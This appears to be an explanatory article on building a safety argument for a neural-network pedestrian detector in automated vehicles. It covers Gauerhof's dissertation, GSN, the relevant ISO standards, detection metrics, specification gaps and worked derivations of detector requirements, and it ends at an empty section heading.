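# The safety argument for a neural-network perception function: linking specification and realisation from design to validation

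## What a safety case for a neural-network detector has to show

A perception function is the part of an automated vehicle that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs, which signs apply and where other people are. Engineers now mostly build such functions with deep neural networks (DNNs). A DNN's behaviour comes from numerical weights that training sets from examples, so engineers don't write rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

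A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. With conventional software, engineers can trace a safety requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. A trained network has no such lines, so the argument has to draw on the requirements, the data, the training, the tests and whatever monitors the network on the road. Lydia Gauerhof's *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), a dissertation she defended at LMU Munich in September 2023, develops such an argument for one component, a pedestrian detector.

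### From an image to labelled boxes

A camera image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual kind of DNN for images, slides small filters over this grid. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it, and the layer passes a nonlinear function of that sum to the next layer. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns built from these. The patterns need not match anything a person would name, such as a leg or a head. The network outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a confidence score. The developers pick a threshold, and the detector discards every box that scores below it. Gauerhof warns that the score is not the probability that somebody is there.

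Before training, people draw boxes by hand around the pedestrians in thousands of images, and these labels serve as the ground truth. The network then processes the images, and a loss function measures how far its boxes and classes are from the labels. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The loss doesn't take danger into account unless the developers add a weighting for it. Without one, missing a child ten metres ahead adds about as much to the loss as missing a pedestrian at the far end of the street.

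The detector can make two kinds of error. If it misses a pedestrian (a false negative), the car may not brake and may hit that person. If it reports a pedestrian who isn't there (a false positive, or ghost), the car may brake hard and be hit from behind. Raising the confidence threshold reduces ghosts but also makes the detector miss more real pedestrians, so any sound measure of the detector has to account for both errors.

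### Counting the errors

Counting starts with a rule for when a predicted box matches a labelled one. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes $A$ and $B$ share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Take a labelled box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a prediction of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Many evaluations accept a match from 0.5 upwards. With that rule fixed, every labelled pedestrian is either a true positive (TP) or a false negative (FN), and every predicted box without a partner is a false positive (FP). Over a test set of $N$ images, the miss rate (MR) and the false positives per image (FPPI) are

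$$\text{MR} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{FPPI} = \frac{FP}{N}$$

Each confidence threshold gives one pair of these values, and sweeping the threshold traces a curve. The log-average miss rate (LAMR) condenses the curve into one number. By the common convention it takes nine values $f_1, \dots, f_9$ of FPPI, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and forms the geometric mean of the miss rates there:

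$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \ln \text{MR}(f_i)\right)$$

A lower LAMR is better. LAMR averages over nine thresholds, but a car on the road runs at only one, so LAMR is not the share of pedestrians that the car will miss.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for detectors with several classes, such as different traffic signs. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, $TP/(TP+FP)$, and recall is the share of labelled objects found, $1-\text{MR}$. The average precision (AP) of a class is the area under its curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$, and mAP is the mean over all $C$ classes:

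$$\text{AP}_c = \int_0^1 p_c(r)\,dr, \qquad \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{AP}_c$$

Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds, which rewards tighter boxes.

A run-time monitor, a component that signals when the network's output should not be trusted, needs a different measure. It gives each input a score $s$ for how abnormal the input is. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of abnormal inputs that the monitor catches against the share of normal inputs on which it raises a false alarm. The area under this curve, AUROC, has a convenient reading:

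$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s(x_{\text{abnormal}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\right)$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

All of these scores are averages, which limits their use in a safety case. In their standard form they ignore how far away a pedestrian is. They also ignore the order of misses. Thirty scattered misses produce the same miss rate as thirty in a row, but at 30 images a second, thirty in a row leave the car without a detection for a full second. Gauerhof adds that machine-learning researchers use such scores mainly to rank methods. The top-ranked method may still not be good enough for the road, and a method with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

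### An argument drawn as a graph

So a good score needs an argument around it, and an argument of this size is hard to check as running text. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a graph. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The table below illustrates the elements of GSN with a fragment of the pedestrian-detection safety case that Gauerhof published with Peter Munk and Simon Burton in 2018, leaving out one intermediate level.

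| Element | What it holds | In the pedestrian safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The detector meets its intended functionality |
| Strategy | The reasoning from a goal to its sub-goals | Argue that the root causes of functional insufficiencies are sufficiently reduced |
| Sub-goal | A narrower claim | The dataset is sufficient for the intended function |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | An evaluation of how attributes are distributed across training, test and validation data |
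| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | The detector is a CNN |
| Justification | A reason for a choice | CNNs win classification contests |
| Assumption | A statement left without support | Performance in contests carries over to classification in general |

Solid arrows connect goals, strategies, sub-goals and solutions from top to bottom. Hollow arrows connect contexts, assumptions and justifications to the goal or strategy they qualify. By drawing sub-goals under a goal, the safety engineer asserts that the goal holds if all the sub-goals do. Loops are forbidden, so no goal can end up supporting itself. A context or assumption applies to the element it is attached to and everything below it, whereas a justification applies only to that element.

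SCSC states plainly that GSN documents an argument but does not make it true. GSN helps a reviewer find claims to challenge, such as the assumption in the last row. Winning a contest on photographs from the web is weak evidence that a network can find pedestrians at dusk, and a reviewer might have missed that assumption in a forty-page report.

### What the standards govern

Three standards documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, cover this area, but none fully settles what the top goal requires.

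As stated in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and excludes their nominal performance, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. The standard therefore applies if a memory error corrupts the network's weights, but not if the network runs exactly as built and still misses a pedestrian against low sun.

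The low-sun case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). This standard addresses functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in the specification or in the performance of the built system that can lead to a hazard without any fault. The low sun is a triggering condition, an environmental circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Most of what can go wrong with a trained detector is of this kind, and Gauerhof places her work mainly under this standard.

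ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the conventional parts around it under ISO 26262, and adds ISO 21448 for functions that rely on cameras, radar or lidar. A pedestrian detector therefore needs all three. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for building a project-specific assurance argument rather than detailed requirements on product or process, because AI applications differ too much and the technology moves too fast. It doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate, so the developer has to set one and defend it in the safety argument.

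A favourable result under ISO 26262 can't replace a SOTIF analysis. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and assigns an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. Low combinations get only the label QM, for quality management, which doesn't mean harmless, though some engineers read it that way. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, give an example from hands-off driving. A perception component checks whether the road suits the feature. If it wrongly finds the road suitable, the feature switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel while the car still needs steering. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated this QM, since the driver remains responsible throughout. Their SOTIF analysis of the same event found possible severe injuries and a situation that drivers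 can normally, but not always, control, which is enough to require further assessment of the remaining risk. They assumed that this risk was too high and did not measure it, so the example doesn't show how often the two ratings diverge in practice.

A fourth document, ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, 2025), covers the whole driving system at automation levels 3 and 4. A person must take over on request at level 3, but a level 4 system doesn't need this backup within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of roads, weather, light and traffic its developers designed it for. One annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

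As of December 2026 all four are in force and all four are moving:

- **ISO 26262.** The 2018 edition stands. A draft to replace its Part 8, on supporting processes, went out for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.
- **ISO 21448.** The 2022 edition stands. A working draft of the second edition has been under study since 3 July 2026.
- **ISO/PAS 8800.** ISO published it in December 2024 and already lists it for revision. On 7 October 2026 it registered ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the opening part of a series of full International Standards.
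- **ISO/TS 5083.** The first edition dates from April 2025, and ISO registered its revision on 1 December 2025.

### Gauerhof's thesis and her test case

ISO/PAS 8800 was still a draft when Gauerhof submitted her dissertation in October 2022. She asked which properties a learned perception function needs to behave safely, and how developers can obtain them. She calls these "essential properties". The network needs performance and robustness, and the data needs relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

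Some of the detector's safety requirements follow from the vehicle's safety goals. If the car must stop for people on a crossing, the detector must find them from far enough away. Other requirements, such as robustness against image noise, depend on the particular network and can't be found by analysing the vehicle alone. The specification therefore can't be completed until there is a network to examine.

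Her central claim is therefore that a comprehensive safety argument needs both specification and realisation. Specification means the stated requirements and operating conditions. Realisation means everything that gives the built function its essential properties and shows that it has them, from data and training to monitors and tests. The dissertation collects seven articles. Three deal mainly with specification, including three gaps between what developers intend, what they write down and what they build. The other four deal with realisation. It is hard to dispute that both are necessary, since test results have to be measured against requirements, and stating a requirement doesn't show that the function meets it. It is harder to tell whether the steps between specification and realisation hold, which can be examined using one detector as an example.

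That detector is deliberately small so that it can run on a vehicle's modest dedicated hardware. It combines SqueezeNet, a CNN designed to have few weights, with a region proposal network, which scans SqueezeNet's features and suggests rectangles likely to contain an object.

Gauerhof trained and tested the detector on JAAD, a public dataset of urban driving described in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016). Its makers built it to study how pedestrians and drivers respond to each other, not to certify detectors. It holds 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, about 82,000 images in all. According to *Pedestrian Motion State Estimation From 2D Pose* (2021), 286 clips come from Europe and 60 from North America. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) lists the locations as Hamburg, Lviv, Kremenchuk, New York and North York in Canada. Most clips show daytime,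 and only a few show night, sunrise or sunset.

The labels reflect the dataset's original purpose. Its makers at first drew boxes only around cars and pedestrians that interact with the driver or need the driver's attention. The version in the 2025 survey has separate categories for bystanders and groups. If a person on the pavement has no box, a correct detection of that person counts as a false positive.

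The number of images also overstates the dataset's variety, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. The clips come from about 240 hours of driving, but at 30 images a second, the 82,000 images amount to roughly 46 minutes of video. The 391,000 pedestrian boxes belong to some 2,800 people, who each appear in about 140 images on average. The number of people and the number of scenes, 346, are better measures of variety.

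## Why specification and realisation are both needed

A detector can meet every stated requirement and still be unsafe, because the requirements may leave something out. Suppose the specification requires the detector to find at least 99% of the pedestrians in a test set of 10,000, 50 of whom are in wheelchairs. A network that misses only the 50 wheelchair users finds 99.5% of the pedestrians, so it passes, even though the car won't brake for anyone in a wheelchair.

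Without a safety specification, an excellent benchmark score proves nothing about hazards. Suppose a network leads a benchmark that counts only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult of 1.70 metres appears 50 pixels tall at 34 metres. A car doing 80 km/h needs about 52 metres to stop if it reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², so it can no longer stop in time once a pedestrian is big enough to count in the benchmark. A shuttle doing 30 km/h needs only about 10 metres, so the same score might be useful evidence for the shuttle. The safety specification has to state the speed, the braking and the distance at which the detector must work, so that readers can tell which case applies.

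### Three gaps between intention and network

In their 2018 safety case, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton trace functional insufficiencies to three root causes, which they took from earlier work on driver assistance and automated driving.

Underspecification means that the intended function is wider than the written one. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) illustrates how easily this happens with an automated braking system, which has a learned pedestrian detector and a brake controller that follows fixed rules. Changes in a pedestrian's size or clothing, or in light or weather, can lead this system to violate its safety requirements. Gauerhof and her co-authors warn that generalising can leave these requirements poorly defined, as might happen if developers tried to cover all such variation with a phrase like "all pedestrians in all weather".

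The semantic gap arises when people rely on knowledge that they never write down. For example, JAAD's first labels left out pedestrians who didn't matter to the driver. A developer who trains a detector on those labels without noting the restriction gives the network a definition of "pedestrian" that appears nowhere in the specification. The problem persists, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as spread across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports, expert knowledge and unspoken expectations. It proposes having large AI models draft candidate requirements, which are then confirmed or rejected using consistency checks, test evidence and human review.

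The deductive gap arises when a wrong assumption enters between one level of the design and the next, so that the built function differs from the specified one. Developers easily assume that a trained network has learnt what the labels mean. If nearly all pedestrians in the training images stand on pavements, the network can lower its loss by using the pavement as a cue. This reliance is not visible during training, and developers may only discover it when the network fails to detect someone walking across a car park.

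The paper breaks each gap down into sub-goals and proposes evidence for each. In the table, overfitting means that a network has learnt peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones, and underfitting means that it hasn't learnt enough even from the training images.

| Gap | Sub-goal | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The developers know the environment well enough | Hazard analysis extended to conditions such as low sun, fog and reflective surfaces; accident databases; explicit list of excluded uses |
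| Underspecification | They know the task well enough | Requirements on invariance, for example to colour or to position in the image |
| Underspecification | Unforeseen influences have little enough effect | Sensitivity studies; reviews of change over time and between regions; run-time monitoring; field tests |
| Semantic gap | The description of pedestrian classes is accurate enough | Specified data subsets covering all variants of a class; formal wording of requirements where possible |
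| Semantic gap | The description of location accuracy is good enough | Evaluation of tolerances and of variation in size and position |
| Semantic gap | The described environment is close enough to the real one | Comparison of the specified validation data with reality; documented fallback modes |
| Deductive gap | The dataset is sufficient | Distribution of attributes across the data; independence from unintended object relations |
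| Deductive gap | Overfitting is low enough | Documented countermeasures, such as artificially varied training images |
| Deductive gap | Underfitting is low enough | A minimum amount of training data for each class variant |
| Deductive gap | The developers understand what influences the network | Visualisation of learnt features; uncertainty estimates; correlations between errors and image features |
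| Deductive gap | The network is robust enough | Tests with shifted, faulty and deliberately manipulated input |
| Deductive gap | The learnt features suit the function | Analysis of how features relate to detections |
| Deductive gap | Changes to parameters or computing platform break no safety requirement (three sub-goals) | A verification specification for each change |

The paper lists 34 kinds of evidence. Almost every sub-goal contains the word "sufficiently", but no item of evidence comes with a threshold, so a reviewer can check that the developers did the work but can't yet check that the result was good enough. The paper also considers formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every possible input. Other researchers had formally verified a small network that makes flight-control decisions, but the paper judges the method unrealistic for pedestrian detection because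 nobody can specify the space of possible street images precisely enough.

The gaps are not sharply distinct. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) defines the semantic gap as any discrepancy between the intended and the specified functionality, which includes underspecification. Burton is an author of both texts. For a safety case, finding a missing requirement matters more than deciding which gap it belongs to.

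### How an omission travels

In the GSN graph, the top goal of intended functionality is qualified by two elements, a statement that pedestrian detection is safety-relevant and a set of assumptions about the environment. The strategy of reducing root causes leads to three sub-goals, each a claim that the developers have reduced the risk from one gap. The claim about underspecification depends on appropriate specification, the claim about the semantic gap on appropriate description, and the claim about the deductive gap on appropriate implementation.

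At one point in the text, the top goal is instead that the function "meets all of its functional requirements", which is a weaker claim. The network that misses every wheelchair user meets its requirements but doesn't do what anybody intended. The top goal has to be the one about intended functionality, or an underspecified detector would satisfy the safety case.

The graph shows the three sub-goals side by side, although they depend on each other. The branch on the semantic gap assumes that the developers understand the intended function well, and the branch on the deductive gap assumes that they have also described it well. If they overlooked something at the start, both later branches rest on a false assumption.

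The paper gives the example of a firefighter. Suppose the specification lists the kinds of people the detector must find, but nobody thinks to include firefighters. The people who collect the data work from that list and have no reason to film a fire scene, so the dataset may contain nobody in a helmet, breathing mask and heavy coat. If so, the loss never penalises the network for missing such a person during training, and the network might fail to detect a firefighter standing in the road.

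The developers are unlikely to notice the omission, because they take their test images from the same dataset. With no firefighters in the test set, the miss rate is the same whether or not the network can detect them. It may well detect them, since a firefighter still has roughly the shape of other pedestrians, but the developers have no evidence either way, and every branch of their safety case looks complete. To catch the omission, they need information from outside their own list. Two items in the authors' evidence, accident databases and field observations, can supply it.

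### What the authors leave open

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton concede that they don't justify the central step of the graph, that reducing the risk from these three gaps is enough. They would have to argue that every functional insufficiency comes from one of the gaps, which is hard to do without stretching their definitions. For example, a camera may barely register a person in dark clothes on an unlit road. The network may then miss the person even if the specification includes such cases, the description is accurate, and the network has learnt all that its images allow. One could still attribute the miss to the deductive gap by arguing that the developers wrongly assumed the camera would be good enough. But if the deductive gap includes every wrong assumption, the three sub-goals cover every insufficiency by definition and give a reviewer little help in finding what is missing.

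They make a similar concession about the assumption under the deductive gap, that the developers have understood and described the intended function. They also give no justification for it. Given the firefighter example, this is probably the more worrying omission, since the whole branch on the network depends on that assumption.

The 2018 paper describes its list of evidence for the deductive gap as incomplete and does not evaluate any of the sub-goals on a real detector. It adds that the industry has not agreed on the "weight of evidence", meaning how much evidence each activity must deliver and when developers may stop. In 2022, Gauerhof's dissertation still listed acceptance criteria for components as a subject for future research. The 2018 graph is therefore more useful as a checklist of points to argue than as a finished argument.

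### Partial specification

An engineer might object that developers use machine learning because nobody can write the specification. According to Annex D of ISO 21448, as Gauerhof quotes it, developers do mainly use machine learning "when a full specification of the problem at hand is not possible", and the annex gives the appearance of pedestrians as an example. Automated vehicles work in what Rueß and Burton call an open context, an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Current certification regimes nevertheless require a correct and complete specification before operation.

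Developers cannot completely specify a pedestrian detector, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. But a safety argument can start from a partial specification, which states properties that any safe detector must have. Salay and Czarnecki proposed this approach for machine learning in 2019.

Reliability requirements for a perception function can use human vision as the reference. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) cites earlier work that derived such requirements from image changes that don't affect human performance. For example, if a little blur doesn't stop people from seeing a pedestrian, it shouldn't stop the detector either. These requirements don't need a definition of a pedestrian, but they don't help with scenes that people also find hard, many of which are dangerous.

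Another way is to limit the error that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts" for this. Let $h(x,e)$ be the output of the perception module when the vehicle is in the true state $x$, such as its offset from the lane centre, and the environment is $e$, such as the light. The contract $M$ assigns to each state a set of acceptable outputs. The module conforms to it over a set of environments $E'$ if

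$$h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in R,\ e \in E'$$

where $R$ is a set of safe states. The contract must also be tight enough that the vehicle stays within $R$ whichever acceptable output its controller receives. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and for automated landing. In both cases a handful of numbers describe the true state. A busy street has no such short description, so it is unclear how far the method carries over to pedestrians.

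Ordinary requirements can also be usefully partial, as Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show for a lane detector in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. In a conventional template, the requirement is that the detector must pass the detected lane positions to the lane tracker whenever markings are visible. A detector that places every lane a metre too far left meets this requirement. They therefore add to the template an operating context, a metric with a threshold, the number of images over which the threshold applies, a tolerated probability of failure and a confidence level. They write the requirements for one slice of the ODD at a time, such as sunshine and then rain, and add slices until together they cover every condition that affects the network.

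Partial specification still leaves a remainder, and a small remainder can dominate the risk. Let $u$ be the share of encounters with pedestrians that fall outside the specification, $m_S$ the miss rate inside it and $m_U$ the miss rate outside it. The overall miss rate is

$$m = (1-u)\,m_S + u\,m_U$$

Suppose 1% of encounters ($u$) are with pedestrians that the specification doesn't cover, and the detector misses half of these ($m_U$) but only 0.1% of the rest ($m_S$). The overall miss rate is then about 0.6%, and more than four-fifths of the misses come from that 1%. Verification against the specification can lower $m_S$, but it doesn't measure $u$ or $m_U$. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton accept that a specification will have gaps, so they also ask for run-time monitoring and for field observations that feed back into the specification. This answers the objection, but it also means that a "comprehensive"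 safety argument can't cover everything in advance.

### Would enough safe driving do instead?

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton argue that a fleet's long record of driving without hurting anyone can't replace a specification, because a safely driven route doesn't include all environmental conditions and therefore doesn't show that failures are absent. They accept test driving only as a supplement to a structured and validated specification.

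Their reply works against a fixed distance on a convenient route, but less well against a large fleet in its real operating area. A specification is incomplete too, and driving can reveal cases that nobody thought to specify, such as a firefighter. Mileage also measures harm directly, without relying on a chain of sub-goals, any of which may be poorly supported. A driving record is strong evidence about the accident rate, even with a poor specification, if the roads are representative, the software stays the same and the distance is long enough to give a statistically reliable estimate.

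But those conditions are hard to meet. The record is available only after the car has exposed people to the risk, and it doesn't automatically transfer to a retrained network or another city. It also gives developers little guidance on what to repair, because an uneventful trip doesn't reveal which pedestrians the detector missed. And someone still has to decide which events count as failures. If the detector loses a pedestrian for two seconds while the car is turning away, the lapse won't appear in a record of collisions, even though it would be an error under a specification.

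Benchmarks are weaker evidence than driving records, since they measure the detector without the vehicle. One remedy is to score the detector separately on different slices of the test data. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes a protocol that derives these slices from safety concerns, divides a limited audit budget among them and avoids strong claims where a slice holds few examples. This makes the results more relevant to safety, but somebody has to choose the slices, and a developer who decides that children at dusk need their own slice has already begun to write a specification.

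### What an audit of driving software found

In a 2023 study, Kochanthara and colleagues examined how far Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, meets a safety specification. An earlier version of their data package, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), describes their method. They limited the ODD to 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway, and described it in detail. They derived safety goals for the whole vehicle from a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They then used fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to combinations of causes, to translate these goals into goals for individual components and then into safety requirements. Some requirements concerned conventional software and others were specific to machine learning. For each requirement, they listed design choices that would fulfil it, searched the documents and other artefacts of Apollo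 7.0 for such a choice, and recorded a verdict with reasons.

Apollo's design fulfilled 38 of the 58 safety requirements derived for it, but it did not fulfil most of those specific to machine learning. The ODD was short and simple, with none of the crossings and crowded pavements of a city, so an unusually hard environment doesn't explain the shortfall.

The assessors judged only the design. They counted a requirement as fulfilled if they found a suitable design decision for it, so the trained networks might still perform badly. Baidu may also have met some of the unfulfilled requirements in work that it didn't publish, and it has released newer versions since. The count therefore doesn't measure how safely Apollo drives, but it suggests that a working perception system can exist without much of the design that a safety argument for its learned parts would need.

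*From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) took up part of this work by checking the code of 178 perception models from KITTI and nuScenes, two public leaderboards for 3D object detection. It counted a repository as production-ready if automatic analysis found no critical errors and no high-severity security vulnerabilities. Thirteen repositories (7.3%) qualified. In 69, the code contained a pattern that silently ignores errors, so a lidar reading could fail while the system reports normal operation. A better detection score wouldn't reveal this problem. However, most of this is research code that was not intended for use in a car, and the study did not derive safety requirements for the models, so its 7.3% can't be compared with Apollo's 38 out of 58.

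Shahbeigi and colleagues started from the specification. In their lane-detection study, they traced requirements from a vehicle-level hazard down to the network's precision and recall, and gave a reason for each step. They did not test a trained network against those requirements.

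## From a vehicle hazard to requirements on the detector

A car that doesn't stop at a pedestrian crossing can kill someone who is crossing. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derive requirements for a pedestrian detector from this hazard in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. They start with one requirement on the whole vehicle, "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing", where "Ego" is the automated car. They then work out what the detector has to deliver so that the rest of the car can meet this requirement.

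The scenario is limited to a car driving on UK roads in daylight and changing weather, where people cross only at the crossing. A stereo camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second. The five requirements would apply equally to a detector without a neural network. Each depends on an assumption about something outside the detector.

| Requirement on the detector | Assumption behind it |
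|---|---|
| RQ1: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position | The car needs 50 metres to stop comfortably; people more than a metre from the crossing won't cross before the car arrives |
| RQ1.1: miss no object in more than 1 of 5 frames | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
| RQ1.2: place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position | 50 cm leaves a sufficient safety margin |
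| RQ2: perform as required in every situation within the ODD | Outside the ODD, the car switches to a fail-safe or manual mode |
| RQ3: perform as required despite defined failures of other components | Failure analysis finds the relevant failures, and the vehicle's safety case covers the rest |

The 14 requirements on the data (RQ4 to RQ17) derive from these five, so a mistake at this stage can carry over into the dataset.

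The one-metre assumption under RQ1 fails for a pedestrian who starts three metres from the crossing. A car doing 60 km/h covers 50 metres in three seconds. Walking at 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the crossing after 2.1 seconds, when the car is 14 metres away and can't stop in time. The detector would keep running in the meantime, but RQ1 sets a requirement only for the moment when the car is 50 metres away. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest predicting pedestrians' paths to avoid needless stops for people walking away, but the car needs this prediction even more for people walking towards the crossing.

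RQ2 and RQ3 leave the hardest cases to other parts of the car. RQ2 is enough only if another part detects that the car has left its ODD, for example when daylight is fading. RQ3 covers only failures that engineers have listed, such as a lens that gets scratched with age. Neither contains a number of its own, since "as required" refers to RQ1 and its refinements.

### Why 50 metres?

Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h. They assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows the car by about 20 km/h per second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, so it covers 25 metres, half the 50 metres in RQ1.

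The full stopping distance $d$ also depends on the delay $\tau$ before the brakes act. With speed $v$ and deceleration $a$,

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If braking takes 25 metres, the other 25 correspond to a delay of 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h. Such a delay is plausible, because the car has to confirm the detection, decide to stop and build up brake pressure, but the paper doesn't mention one. The 50 metres could also be a mistake, since multiplying the initial speed of 16.7 m/s by three seconds gives the same distance but ignores that the car slows down. Or the figure may be based on gentler braking.

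| Deceleration | Delay | Stopping distance from 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 m/s² (20 km/h per second) | none | 25 m |
| 5.6 m/s² | 1.5 s | 50 m |
| 2.8 m/s² | none | 50 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | none | 69 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 1.5 s | 94 m |

The last two rows use the comfortable braking rate of 2.01 m/s² that Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) set for the automated car in their case study in *The missing link*. That car's emergency braking reaches only 2.86 m/s². By that standard, 5.6 m/s² is not comfortable, and a detector that first finds people at 50 metres would do so too late for a gentle stop.

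The detector's design depends on whether the 50 metres in RQ1 include a delay before braking. If they include a delay of 1.5 seconds, the system has 45 images in which to confirm that somebody is there. If they are all braking distance, the car has to start braking based on the image it takes at 50 metres.

A safety argument should therefore state the speed, the deceleration and the delay as assumptions attached to RQ1. If slower software in a later version of the car adds half a second to the delay, the required distance rises from 50 to 58 metres, but a detector built to find people at 50 metres still passes its tests. If the argument lists the delay, whoever changes the software can see that RQ1 depends on it and needs to be revised.

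### From metres to pixels

The network receives pixels, so its developers need to know how large a person is in the image. For a simple pinhole camera, a person of height $H$ at distance $Z$ has a height in pixels of

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}, \qquad f = \frac{W/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $W$ the image width and $\theta$ the horizontal field of view. Gauerhof and colleagues name a Bosch stereo camera with 1,280 by 960 pixels but don't give its field of view. Two trade reports on a Bosch stereo camera, Gardner Business Media's *Bosch's camera enables emergency braking* and Autocar Pro's *Bosch makes emergency braking possible using just a video sensor*, put it at 50 degrees. The product name and resolution match, so this is probably the same camera.

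With these values $f$ is about 1,370 pixels, so at 50 metres an adult of 1.70 metres is 47 pixels tall and a child of 1.10 metres is 30 pixels tall. Gauerhof and colleagues tested their detector only on pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. Through this camera, the adult reaches that size at 47 metres and the child at 30 metres. If braking takes 25 metres, the car has 1.3 seconds left to react to the adult and 0.3 seconds to react to the child. Even a perfect result on those tests would therefore leave RQ1 unproven, especially for children.

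A new camera can change the detection task even if the wording of RQ1 stays the same. Bosch (2018) listed a field of view of 50 degrees to each side and more than two megapixels for its next generation of stereo cameras. If such an image is 1,920 pixels wide, an adult at 50 metres is about 27 pixels tall by the pinhole formula. The wider view helps the car detect people at the roadside but gives the network far less detail at a distance.

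Converting RQ1.2 to pixels also shows that an error of 50 cm is much harder to avoid in distance than to the side. At 50 metres, 50 cm to the side corresponds to 14 pixels, which is a generous tolerance. A stereo camera calculates distance from the shift of an object between its two images. Bosch gave the lens spacing as 12 cm, so this shift is 3.3 pixels at 50 metres and changes by only about a thirtieth of a pixel if the person stands half a metre further away.

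RQ1.2 doesn't distinguish between sideways errors and errors in distance. A sideways error of half a metre can determine whether the car treats somebody as standing on the road or beside it, but the same error in distance hardly affects a stop that begins 50 metres away. Separate tolerances would be easier to meet and justify.

### One missed frame in five

If RQ1.1 is read as an average, the detector may miss 20% of frames in any order, including two consecutive seconds of a ten-second video. A stricter reading allows at most one miss in any five consecutive frames. Only the stricter reading fits the stated reason for the requirement, which is that the next component ignores single-frame changes.

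Suppose the detector misses a given pedestrian in 5% of frames and each miss is independent of the others. The probability of two or more misses in five frames is

$$1 - 0.95^5 - 5 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.95^4 \approx 0.023$$

This 2.3% applies to a single group of five frames, but an approach to a crossing contains many overlapping groups. Over the 45 frames of a 1.5-second delay, the chance that the detector breaks the requirement at least once is 29%. To bring that down to 1%, the developers would have to cut the miss rate to about 0.8% per frame.

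Misses are unlikely to be independent, though. If the detector misses somebody in a dark coat against a dark hedge in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, because the two frames look almost the same. The table compares three detectors that all miss 5% of frames. In the middle row, the probability of a miss is 80% if the detector also missed in the previous frame.

| How misses relate | Two or more misses in five frames | All five frames missed |
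|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.3% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 80% chance that a miss follows a miss | 6.4% | 1 in 49 |
| Each pedestrian missed in every frame or in none | 5.0% | 1 in 20 |

Correlation roughly doubles or triples the rate at which the detector violates RQ1.1, but it makes a complete loss of the pedestrian tens of thousands of times more likely. Two misses in five frames and five misses in five frames each count as one violation of RQ1.1. A requirement on the longest permitted run of misses would distinguish the two cases, but to set that limit, engineers need to know how long a run the next component can tolerate.

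### Finding the errors that matter

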